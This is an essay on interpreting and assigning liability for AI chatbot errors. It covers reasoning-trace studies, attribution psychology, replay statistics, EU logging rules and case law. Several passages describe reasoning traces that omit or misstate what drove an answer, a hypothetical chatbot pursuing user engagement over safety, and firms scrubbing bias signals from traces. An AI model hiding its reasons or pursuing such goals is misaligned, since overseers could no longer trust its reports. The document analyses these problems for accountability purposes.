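Anyone who judges intent from a trace has to work out which parts of it led to the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can do this. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school mathematics problems. They then deleted one sentence at a time, had the model continue from the shortened text, and checked whether the meaning of a later sentence changed. If it did, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They set the temperature to zero so that random sampling would not cause the changes.

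Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about these traces. For each question, they chose which of four earlier sentences the model had needed in order to write a marked sentence. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence gives the length of each sprint. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although an obvious choice is the earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem.

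Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, the most popular choice was correct only 40% of the time. Experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Participants' accuracy did differ significantly by model, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B.

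The test uses a narrow definition of dependence, though. Deleting the sentence that repeats the 60 metres may change nothing, even if the model would normally have relied on it, because the model can still take the figure from the problem itself. Philosophers of causation know this difficulty from cases with a backup cause, where the outcome would have happened anyway. A deletion can also change the next sentence without changing the final answer. The result therefore shows that a sentence can seem to follow from another without depending on it in this sense, but not that readers would misjudge which reason decided a piece of medical advice.

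Readers also overlook flaws in the reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people a picture, a short moral scenario and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed a crucial step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound cases, so some of their correct reports were probably guesses.

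The more participants agreed with the AI's verdict, the more they trusted it (a correlation of 0.82). Those who missed an error in its reasoning trusted it almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while those who reported the error trusted it much less (1.99). Confident wording such as "definitely" lowered the share of participants who reported an error from 47% with neutral wording to 41%, but did not increase trust in the AI.

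In the emergency case, the patient reads the trace before anything has gone wrong and may be relieved to read that he has only a strained muscle. A juror reads the same text knowing that this conclusion was wrong, and is likely to look harder for the flaw. If the trace never considered a heart attack, the flaw is a missing step, which is the kind of error people notice least. The juror might therefore blame the patient for failing to notice something most people in his position would have missed.

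### How accurate traces are

Models generally answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning, and Levy and colleagues showed, by deleting sentences from traces, that some sentences affect what comes later. But a trace can mislead readers by including steps that made no difference to the answer or by leaving out something that did. Lack and colleagues cite studies in which traces did not faithfully represent how a model reached its answer, and Levy and colleagues cite others that found mismatches between traces and final answers.

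Omissions from a reasoning trace are especially hard to detect by reading it. A medical chatbot could give women less urgent advice than men while its traces mentioned only symptoms. To detect this, a tester would have to change the patient's sex, keep the rest of the description the same and compare the advice over many runs, since a single difference could be due to sampling. A summary of the trace can also leave out something important that the trace included.

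In the experiments on discriminatory reasons, participants blamed the developer more when the AI stated a sexist reason than when it gave none. This suggests that a company whose reasoning traces revealed a bias could look worse than a competitor whose system had the same bias but wrote innocent-looking traces. If the public punishes only the first company, both have an incentive to remove signs of bias from the traces rather than correct the biased advice.

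### What a trace can prove about intent

A complete trace is good evidence of which possibilities came up before the answer. If the trace mentions a heart attack and the answer recommends rest, the software did produce a warning. This matters most for judging the company, which could have programmed the service to hold back any recommendation to rest when the trace mentioned a heart attack. A critic can fault the company for not doing so without taking a view on whether the chatbot has a mind.

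The trace is weaker evidence of purpose. If it contains a sentence about keeping the user in the conversation, an investigator with access to the model could test whether this goal influenced the advice by having the model continue from the trace many times with the sentence and many times without it. If bad advice is rarer without the sentence, the sentence made a difference. If nothing changes, the sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have picked up the same goal from elsewhere in the text, as it could with the 60 metres.

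The software samples the reasoning trace at random, as it does the answer, so a harmful plan may appear in one run and not in the next. One appearance shows that the model can produce such a plan, but not that it has a stable goal. An innocent-looking trace proves even less, because a harmful goal may have influenced the answer without appearing in the text.

Philosophers would still disagree about whether a goal that demonstrably changed the advice was an intention. Keshet would say it was not, because he thinks the words mean nothing to the model. List could accept it as an intention if the best explanation of the chatbot's behaviour in many situations had to include that goal. Neither could settle the question from the wording of a single trace.

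A trace also cannot show that anyone at the company wanted the patient to stay at home. Better evidence would be the instructions the company gave the model, the behaviour it rewarded in training, and what its staff knew about the results.

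## What repeat runs show, and what records should be kept

When the relative in the emergency case asks the chatbot the same question again, the answer may change how she explains the bad advice, because an error that comes up every time suggests a different explanation from one that came up once. The number of attempts matters a great deal to an investigator who repeats the question to find out what the company should have noticed.

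### What people infer from a failure that recurs

In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people explain an act by considering whether other people do the same, whether this person also does it in other situations, and whether the person does it every time this situation comes up. Suppose John laughs at a comedian. If hardly anyone else laughs, John laughs at almost every comedian, and he has almost always laughed at this one, people will attribute the laugh to John. If he has almost never laughed at this comedian before, they will attribute it to the circumstances, such as the atmosphere in the club that night.

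McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested the model on 87 Yale students. Of these, 23 read about 16 events like John's laughter with no further information, and explained 24% of them by something about the person. The other 64 also received the three comparisons. When all three pointed to the person, as in the first version of John's story, they gave this kind of explanation 86% of the time. Regularity accounted for 41% of the variation in how often students explained events by circumstances, while neither of the other comparisons accounted for more than 8%.

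On this model, people will attribute a chatbot's error to circumstances if it happened once, but not if it happens every time. But the chatbot may not be the cause of a recurring error. If John always laughs at this comedian, everyone else does too, and John rarely laughs at other comedians, the comedian is probably funny. In cases like that, McArthur's students attributed 61% of events to whatever the person was reacting to, such as the comedian. Likewise, if every chatbot tells the patient to wait, his description may be misleading.

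In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, Weiner (1985) also separates where a cause lies from how long it lasts. Someone may row across a lake easily because the lake is narrow or because the wind is behind the boat. Both causes are outside the rower, but the lake will still be narrow tomorrow, while the wind may change. Weiner argues that people expect an outcome to recur if they think its cause is lasting, or stable, wherever the cause lies. In one study he reviews, customers who blamed a faulty product on a bad company wanted their money back, while those who blamed a bad shipment preferred an exchange. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Weiner maintains that the findings on stability and expectations replicate.

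The table applies both theories to the emergency case.

| What repeat runs show | Likely explanation (Kelley) | Likely expectation (Weiner) |
|---|---|---|
| This chatbot is always wrong, others are right | The chatbot, or the way it handles this description | The error will recur |
| This chatbot is always wrong, and so are others | The description | The error will recur |
| This chatbot was wrong once and is otherwise right | Circumstances | The error may not recur |

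A chatbot that samples its words doesn't quite fit either theory. The draw that produced the word "soon" was a passing circumstance, but the 27% chance of drawing it was a lasting feature of the system. GPT-5 gave bad advice in three runs out of ten, and one bad run doesn't make the next any safer. People who call the error bad luck may expect otherwise, as in the gambler's fallacy Weiner describes, where people who have just lost at a game of chance expect to win the next round. A family that treats the bad advice like a bad shipment and keeps using the chatbot faces the same risk if it enters the same prompt again.

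The explanation also affects blame. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, people tend to excuse an actor when they attribute a bad act to something outside the actor. An observer who attributes the error to an unlucky draw might therefore excuse the chatbot. Whether she also excuses the company should depend on whether she knows it chose to use random draws.

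However, people may judge the chatbot after a single failure. When McArthur's students had no further information about everyday events, such as Sue being afraid of a dog, they named the person as the cause 35 times and the dog, or whatever else the person was reacting to, three times. Even when they learned that the person had almost never acted that way before, they cited lasting traits more often than McArthur thought logical.

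People also judge other AI systems by one system's failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people on government uses of AI, such as allocating benefits. Participants generalised an algorithm's failure more widely than a human's, which the researchers attribute to a belief that AI systems are much alike. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people read too much into an AI's failures at tasks that humans find easy. Someone who finds the patient's emergency easy to recognise may therefore dismiss the chatbot after one bad answer, even if it would have been right on the next 999 runs.

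### Showing people one answer or ten

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested whether seeing a model's answers vary changes how people view the model. Each of the 19 participants received one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, a logic puzzle about siblings, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how to balance work and life. They each read a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers sampled at temperature 1, and another ten in which colours marked similar passages. The researchers told them to imagine they had asked the question ten separate times.

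Ratings of trust, and of how humanlike the model seemed, did not differ significantly between the three displays, but with only 19 participants this is weak evidence that the displays had no effect. Even if the average difference between two displays had been zero, the margin of error would have been about half a standard deviation of the participants' individual differences either way. By a rough calculation, a real effect of 0.3 standard deviations had only about a one in four chance of reaching significance. Most participants were graduate students, many of them in computer science, and as a group they had little tendency to see machines as human.

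Opposite effects may also have cancelled each other out. The ten answers about Jupiter agreed on the main point, while the ten to the logic puzzle contradicted one another. In the interviews, a participant who had read the Jupiter answers said their consistency made the model seem confident and worth trusting. One who had read the puzzle answers concluded that "it has no idea what it's talking about." Averaging these two reactions could give a result near zero even though both people had changed their minds.

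Interview participants also interpreted the same variation in different ways. One dismissed the puzzle answers as "word salad", but another found the model very lifelike because its answers differed so much. A third, who had asked for advice about work, said that a person asked ten times would also keep the main point and change the wording. A fourth took differing answers about the lightbulb as a sign of wide knowledge. An observer of the emergency case could therefore see a fluke, a choice or incompetence. Nineteen people are far too few to tell how common each reaction is.

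Larger experiments have found that contradictions lower people's opinion of an AI's ability. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, and gave them one, two or three AI-written passages answering it. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Contradictory passages lowered ratings of the AI's capacity by about 0.16 standard deviations, after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct. They also slightly improved scores on a test of what the passages said, apparently because some readers slowed down to compare them.

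Contradictions also affected what people did. Among participants who read three passages and had first guessed a different country from the AI, 19 of 21 switched to its answer when the passages agreed. When the passages disagreed, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, studied contradictions within a single answer. They had 604 people answer factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. One of its answers included the statements that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is completely banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. Whether Theta was right made no significant difference.

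So people use consistency as a sign of truth, which is reasonable when they have no other evidence. But this sign would mislead them about GPT-4.5-preview, which was wrong in all ten runs about every patient who could safely have stayed at home.

None of these three studies measured blame. A chatbot that contradicts itself seems less capable, and in Weiner's scheme low aptitude is lasting and uncontrollable. People might therefore excuse the chatbot and blame the company for using an inadequate system to give medical advice.

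### When equally accurate models disagree

A decision can be arbitrary even if nothing random happens when the system makes it. Two models may be equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person. A company that uses one of them to screen job applicants may reject someone the other would have invited for an interview. The applicant would get the same result every time, because the system is deterministic, but the company could just as well have used the other model.

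In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 358 people to each rate the fairness of one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours or upgrading airline passengers, before and after learning that an equally good model would decide some cases differently. Overall ratings did not change significantly. Participants became slightly more doubtful that the decisions would be good and fair, but slightly more willing to accept the use of AI.

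Participants had much clearer views on how to settle the disagreements. When Meyer and colleagues offered them pairs of remedies, they chose a human expert in 80% of the pairs that included one, and a random choice in 28% of the pairs that included that. The preference for an expert was stronger when the stakes were high. Some philosophers recommend random choice because it spreads errors instead of always rejecting the same people, and people generally accept lotteries for scarce goods. The researchers suggest that people may expect a learning system to work out the best answer, so a lottery seems too crude.

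Participants also disliked keeping the original model's decision, even though it involves no chance. They seem to object that nobody has looked into a case that the evidence leaves open, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't address that objection. In the emergency case, the equivalent of their favourite remedy would be to ask the model the question several times and pass it to a nurse if the answers differ.

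### What a failed replay shows

After a complaint, a company will usually try to reproduce the error. Suppose the chatbot gives the bad advice with probability $p$ each time it receives the patient's words. The chance of seeing the error at least once in $n$ independent replays is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the error occurs once in 1,000 runs, 300 replays have a 26% chance of showing it, and 3,000 replays have a 95% chance.

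An investigator who has seen no errors in $n$ replays can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the error rate. The probability that a system with error rate $p$ makes no errors in $n$ replays is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so the investigator can rule it out with 95% confidence. The approximation is good for large $n$, and the table gives exact values.

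| Replays, all without an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance that these replays would have shown a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

"We could not reproduce it" therefore means little unless the company says how many times it tried. An engineer who gets good answers in all ten tries still can't rule out that one patient in four gets bad advice.

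A replay that fails to reproduce the answer is also weak evidence about whether the patient told the truth. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the patient misremembered the answer and that the chatbot has a 1-in-1,000 fault. If the fault exists, there is a 74% chance that 300 replays will all miss it, so 300 failures to reproduce the answer lower the probability of a fault only from 50% to 43%. After 3,000 failures, the probability falls to about 5%.

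These calculations assume that the replays are independent and that the system hasn't changed. If an engineer runs the model 3,000 times with the same seed on a server with consistent arithmetic, she gets the same text 3,000 times and has in effect made one attempt. Replays at temperature zero on an idle server can also mislead, because the variation that remains at that setting depends on how many other requests the server is handling. If the provider has updated the model since the accident, the replays test a different system.

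Reproducing the error doesn't prove what the chatbot told the patient that day either, but it shows that the chatbot can give the advice, which makes his account more credible. A few replays also give a poor estimate of how often the error occurs. Three bad answers in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. An investigator needs about 900 runs to estimate a rate near 30% to within three percentage points.

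### What a record has to contain

An investigator can find out what the chatbot told the patient from a reliable copy of the conversation alone, but she needs much more to generate the same answer again.

| Item | Why an exact replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A provider may update a model without changing its name |
| Full input | The company's hidden instructions, earlier messages and uploaded files all affect the scores |
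| Settings | Temperature and any limits on which tokens the software may draw change the odds |
| Seed | It fixes the series of random numbers, though the investigator must also know where in the series the answer began |
| Tool results | A web search may return different pages a week later |
| Hardware and software | Different chips and routines round numbers differently |
| Batch conditions | The number of requests processed together can change the rounding |
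| Output, including any reasoning trace | The investigator has to check that the replay matches the original |

Most of these items take up little space. The seed is a single number, and the conversation is usually a few pages of text. The model, however, can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and no log can restore it if the provider has deleted it.

An exact replay confirms that the record is complete, but it isn't very useful for judging the company, because any deterministic process gives the same output when it is rerun with the same inputs. Whether the company was careless depends on how often the error occurs and what would have prevented it, and an investigator can study both without the seed. She can send the recorded input to the same model several thousand times with fresh random numbers and count the bad answers, then count again after lowering the temperature or adding an instruction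 to mention emergency services. If the instruction cuts the rate from 30% to 1%, she has found a precaution that the company could have taken.

The stored text also allows a test that takes less computation. The investigator can feed the chatbot's answer back into the model and compute how probable each token was when the software drew it. In the earlier example, this would show that "soon" had a probability of 27% and "now" had 73% when the software drew "soon". If every important word in the bad advice had a probability close to 100%, most patients who type the same words will get the same error, so it wasn't bad luck. The test requires the model, the full input and the settings, but not the seed.

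The chatbot can give the same bad advice in many wordings, so the probability of any one wording is not the error rate. But the test does show where the answer went wrong, so the investigator knows where to begin further runs.

### What the law requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, including those intended for triage of emergency patients. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can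 change these periods.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

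None of the three articles mentions seeds, temperature or replay. Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. A company with a triage system could plausibly log only the time, the model version and the final recommendation, and argue that this is enough to monitor the system. That log would show that a patient got bad advice, but an investigator couldn't use it to estimate how often others with the same symptoms got bad advice.

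Six months is also short, because a family may need longer than that to learn that a chatbot contributed to a death, and longer still to find a lawyer. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, so an investigator might know in detail how the system worked but have no record of what it told the patient. Article 73 offers some protection by requiring the provider, after a serious incident, to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

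A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside these duties, because the category depends largely on what the provider intends the system for. If a company offers its chatbot as a general assistant, a patient who asks it about chest pain doesn't turn it into a triage system. But a hospital that adopts the same chatbot for triage can become subject to the provider's duties.

### The costs of keeping more

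Keeping more detailed records reduces users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a thief could steal any stored conversation or a court could demand it. EU data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. A provider could keep full records only of conversations about possible emergencies, but its software would then have to recognise an emergency, which the chatbot failed to do for this patient. The provider could also give users a digitally signed copy of the record, so that the patient decides whether to keep the text and the company can't later dispute it.

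Exact replay raises a further privacy problem. On an ordinary server, the patient's answer can depend on which requests the server processed alongside his, so a complete record of the conditions might have to include strangers' conversations. A company can avoid storing those conversations by using routines that give the same result at every batch size, but these routines are slower.

For most investigations, neither burden seems justified. The conversation, the hidden instructions, the tool results, the settings and a preserved copy of the model are enough to establish what the patient read and estimate how often the error occurs. Recording the seed as well takes almost no extra effort. Exact batch conditions matter mainly when someone suspects that the record is false, or when the fault lies in the server rather than the model.

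### Warning users that answers vary

Many chatbots carry a short notice that they can make mistakes. The notice applies to every answer, so it doesn't help a patient decide which one to doubt. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require them to explain that the same question might get a different answer next time.

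In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, some participants watched a video of up to five minutes before using Theta. The video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Overall, these participants agreed with Theta about as often as people who had seen no video (75% against 76%). When Theta contradicted itself, however, they agreed only 57% of the time, and the drop was statistically larger than among people who had seen no video. This general explanation seems to have made them quicker to act on a visible sign of trouble, but not more cautious overall. The patient in the emergency case saw one fluent answer with no such sign, and a line of small print is a much weaker intervention than a video.

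A notice may do more to change who gets the blame. A patient who has read that the chatbot makes mistakes seems better able to foresee and prevent the harm, and both count toward blame in the path model. In the mushroom experiments, participants already thought they could have asked an expert, and a warning would make that thought come more easily. But the notice also proves the company knew about the problem. A company that knows its chatbot sometimes misses emergencies has more ways to prevent the harm than a patient with chest pain.

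A notice that mentions randomness could shift blame in other ways. Readers might attribute the error to circumstances, as Kelley's model implies, and expect it not to recur. They might also hold the machine more responsible, as participants in Björnsson and Shepherd's study did when they read that a humanoid could act differently each time. Either reaction could draw attention away from the company that set the temperature.

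An experimenter could measure separately whether a notice informs users and whether it shifts blame. The experiment would test whether users who see the notice catch more of the bad answers, and whether people who read about the accident blame the patient more when the screen carried the notice. A notice could easily shift blame without informing users, which would protect the company and leave patients in the same danger.

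Advice to ask again is more specific, but it helps only if the error is random. Even then, a patient who gets two different answers can't tell which is right. The company could instead run the question ten times and tell him that three answers recommended waiting and seven recommended going to an emergency room. Most people who read that would probably go to the hospital.

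## How liability rules treat predictable and unpredictable systems

The family of the patient in the emergency case can get compensation only if a legal rule makes someone pay. Some rules depend on what the company knew or intended, and others on whether it was careless. Strict liability requires none of these, so a company can owe money for a defective product no matter how careful it was. Random sampling poses the most obvious difficulty for rules about knowledge and intent, because nobody can have known or intended a randomly sampled answer before the software drew it.

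### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

A leading case on this question, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), involved software with no randomness in it. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using software designed almost entirely by its director, Maxime Boonen. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program had placed most of the orders that kept the market going, so orders ran low over the next six days. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought Ethereum for them with bitcoin at the best price available.

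Boonen had given his software a fallback price to use if the market was empty. It was 10 bitcoins for one unit of Ethereum, about 250 times the normal rate. Thirteen trades went through at or just below that price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 units. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 had known it.

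Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The programs were deterministic, which the judges defined as always producing the same output from the same input. The majority reasoned that such a program only carries out its programmer's instructions, so they looked at Boonen's state of mind from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. They included the time after he wrote it because a programmer who discovered a mistake later could otherwise leave the program running to profit from it.

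In the majority's view, Quoine would have succeeded on this point if Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and had set out to exploit this. He did not need to have foreseen the forgotten update. But he had chosen the price mainly to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, so Quoine lost. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts.

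Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen had answered that question at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". B2C2 could have given the bitcoins back without harming itself or anyone else, so Lord Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades. The majority thought this test artificial, because people who let programs trade for them have chosen not to review each contract before it is made.

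The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, especially for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The majority's method would be hard to apply to a chatbot, mainly because the engineers who train a model don't choose its answers one by one. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had chosen the fallback price. Randomness matters less. If his software had added a small random amount to that price, nobody could have predicted the exact figure, but it would still have come from a rule that he wrote and could explain in court. The corrected server at Thinking Machines Lab is deterministic, yet no engineer decided what it would write about Feynman. When the judges wrote that a deterministic program cannot develop its own responses, they treated being deterministic as the same thing as having responses chosen by a programmer.

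The majority's method could still work where a company knows about a type of error. Suppose a company learns from tests that its chatbot tells some emergency patients to wait, but releases it anyway because reassured patients keep using it. A court could find that the company had both knowledge and a motive, even if nobody had foreseen a particular answer. Lord Mance's test is easier to apply because it does not depend on how the program works. If a car dealer's chatbot offers a new car for $1, a judge could ask whether a reasonable buyer would have recognised a mistake, regardless of the chatbot's temperature setting.

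### Foreseeing an answer and foreseeing a rate

A negligence claim does not require intent, but the harm must have been foreseeable. Courts in England and many other countries usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. The company may therefore still be liable even though nobody could have foreseen a bad answer to this patient on this occasion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords ruled in his favour because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

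By the same reasoning, it is enough that the company could have foreseen that the system would advise some patients with these symptoms to wait. Ten test runs would probably have shown this.

Foreseeing harm does not make a company negligent unless it also failed to take a reasonable precaution. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

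$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $L$ is the size of the loss, and $P$ is how much the precaution would have lowered the probability of that loss. The formula works with rates, so it suits a system that fails at random.

System A, the hypothetical chatbot, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on every request. If one bad answer in 50 leads to an injury worth $500,000, the expected harm is 0.001 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 per request. Taking the majority of three answers would cut failures to about three per million requests and the expected harm to about 3 cents per request. Two extra answers cost far less than the $9.97 they would save, so a company that left them out would be careless, even though it could not have known which patients would be injured.

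By the same calculation, chance can excuse the company. Once it uses the majority of three answers, the expected harm falls to 3 cents per request. If every further precaution would cost more than it saved, the company has taken enough care. A patient who gets one of the roughly three bad answers that remain per million then has no claim in negligence, even though the company could have predicted that number.

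### Proving that carelessness caused this answer

The family must also show that the patient would probably have got good advice if the company had been careful. An investigator can test this on a deterministic system by adding the missing precaution, entering the patient's words again and seeing whether the answer changes. If the system samples its answers, she can only compare error rates with and without the precaution.

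Suppose 100 patients type the same words and 30 of them get bad advice and come to harm. If $p$ is the error rate without the precaution and $q$ is the rate with it, the precaution would have spared a share $(p-q)/p$ of the harmed patients. Civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, which gives the following results.

| Error rate with the precaution | Harmed patients it would have spared | Result under the usual rule |
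|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 of 30 (97%) | All 30 can win |
| 10% | 20 of 30 (67%) | All 30 can win |
| 20% | 10 of 30 (33%) | None can win |

In the last row, the company's carelessness harms ten people, and the company pays nobody. In the middle row, its carelessness harms 20 people, and the company pays 30. If a deterministic system had failed the same number of patients, each of whom used different words, replays could have shown which of them the precaution would have saved.

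Comparing the two error rates counts only the improvement that the precaution would have made. The family might argue instead that any new draw would probably have been a good one, since a careful company with an error rate of 20% would have given the patient an 80% chance of good advice. But this argument would also work against a company that had done nothing wrong. If the patient had sent his question a second later, he would have had a 70% chance of a good answer, and the timing was nobody's fault.

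Medical negligence cases raise a similar difficulty. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had reduced a patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the patient's claim by three votes to two because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. Many American states let patients claim for a lost chance. If a court applied that approach to the case in the last row of the table, each of the 30 patients could be compensated for a third of their loss, and the company would pay in total for as much harm as it had caused.

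### When a chatbot invents a crime

American courts have begun to consider known error rates in defamation cases. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up.

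The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. In terms of Hand's formula, Walters had shown that errors were likely, but he had offered no evidence of a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and OpenAI had not.

OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not challenge this. Goldman points out that OpenAI largely sets the industry standard itself, so this comparison will usually favour it. But courts don't have to treat common practice as good enough, because a whole industry can be careless, as Judge Learned Hand ruled in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios.

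The court counted the warnings as part of the care OpenAI had taken. It also held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the story as fact, because Riehl had seen the warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things.

However, the ruling is a poor guide to the emergency case. Riehl found within 90 minutes that the story was false, and Walters admitted that it had done him no damage, whereas the patient believed the chatbot and was harmed. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also doubts that courts will give warnings as much weight once people trust chatbots more.

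A later case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), is about errors that the plaintiff says he had already reported. The activist Robert Starbuck alleges that he told Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 that its chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him, and that Google's legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI made between August 14 and October 17 of that year, including false accusations of rape, abuse of a fictitious ex-wife and shooting a man in the leg.

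Public figures in the United States can win a defamation case only by proving actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody at Google could have known about the story of the shooting before the chatbot produced it. But if Starbuck's allegations are true, the company knew that its chatbot kept inventing misconduct by him. Walters could show only that OpenAI knew its chatbot made errors in general.

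Google argued that Starbuck had not alleged enough to show actual malice, but the court refused to dismiss the case on this or any other ground. He could still lose, because at this stage the court had to assume his allegations were true, Delaware requires only that a claim could conceivably succeed, and Google accepted for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory.

Variation also makes it hard to prove how many people saw a false statement. Tedone notes that chatbots may give different users different answers to similar questions, which would complicate a claim in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to reputation. Starbuck relies partly on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that this figure is unreliable, since his whole complaint is that the chatbot gets facts wrong. According to Claims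 Journal (2026), his claim that Google deliberately built in a bias against him also came from the chatbot. Google's logs and design documents would be better evidence on both points.

### Strict liability for defective software

Under negligence law, some victims of AI errors cannot successfully sue anyone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, calls this a liability gap in its 2025 discussion paper *AI and the law*. As AI systems act with less human direction, it becomes harder to show that any person had the required knowledge, was careless or caused the harm. The paper describes these problems but does not recommend a solution. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees similar gaps for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

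The European Union has closed part of the gap by extending strict product liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Member states have until that date to write the new rules into national law. If a state misses the deadline, victims there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

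The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or a remote server, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They cannot claim for damage to reputation, so Walters could not have used the directive for his claim.

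It is uncertain whether the directive covers bad advice. According to its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, in a case about the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because its health column gave harmful advice about treating pain with horseradish. A chatbot company could likewise argue that information, not a product, harmed the patient. The family could reply that the chatbot is a defective product that generated the advice itself, whereas a columnist wrote the newspaper's advice.

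If the directive applies, the family has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that answers vary would therefore not be enough to avoid liability.

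Randomness may matter more in deciding what counts as the defect. A bottle that leaves a good factory with a flaw and explodes is defective, even if only one bottle in a million has such a flaw. A rare bad answer from a chatbot resembles that bottle, but the patient used the same model as everyone else, not a flawed copy. If judges treat the answer as the defective item, the company will pay for every harmful error. If they judge the chatbot as a whole, the company will pay only if the error rate was higher than people are entitled to expect.

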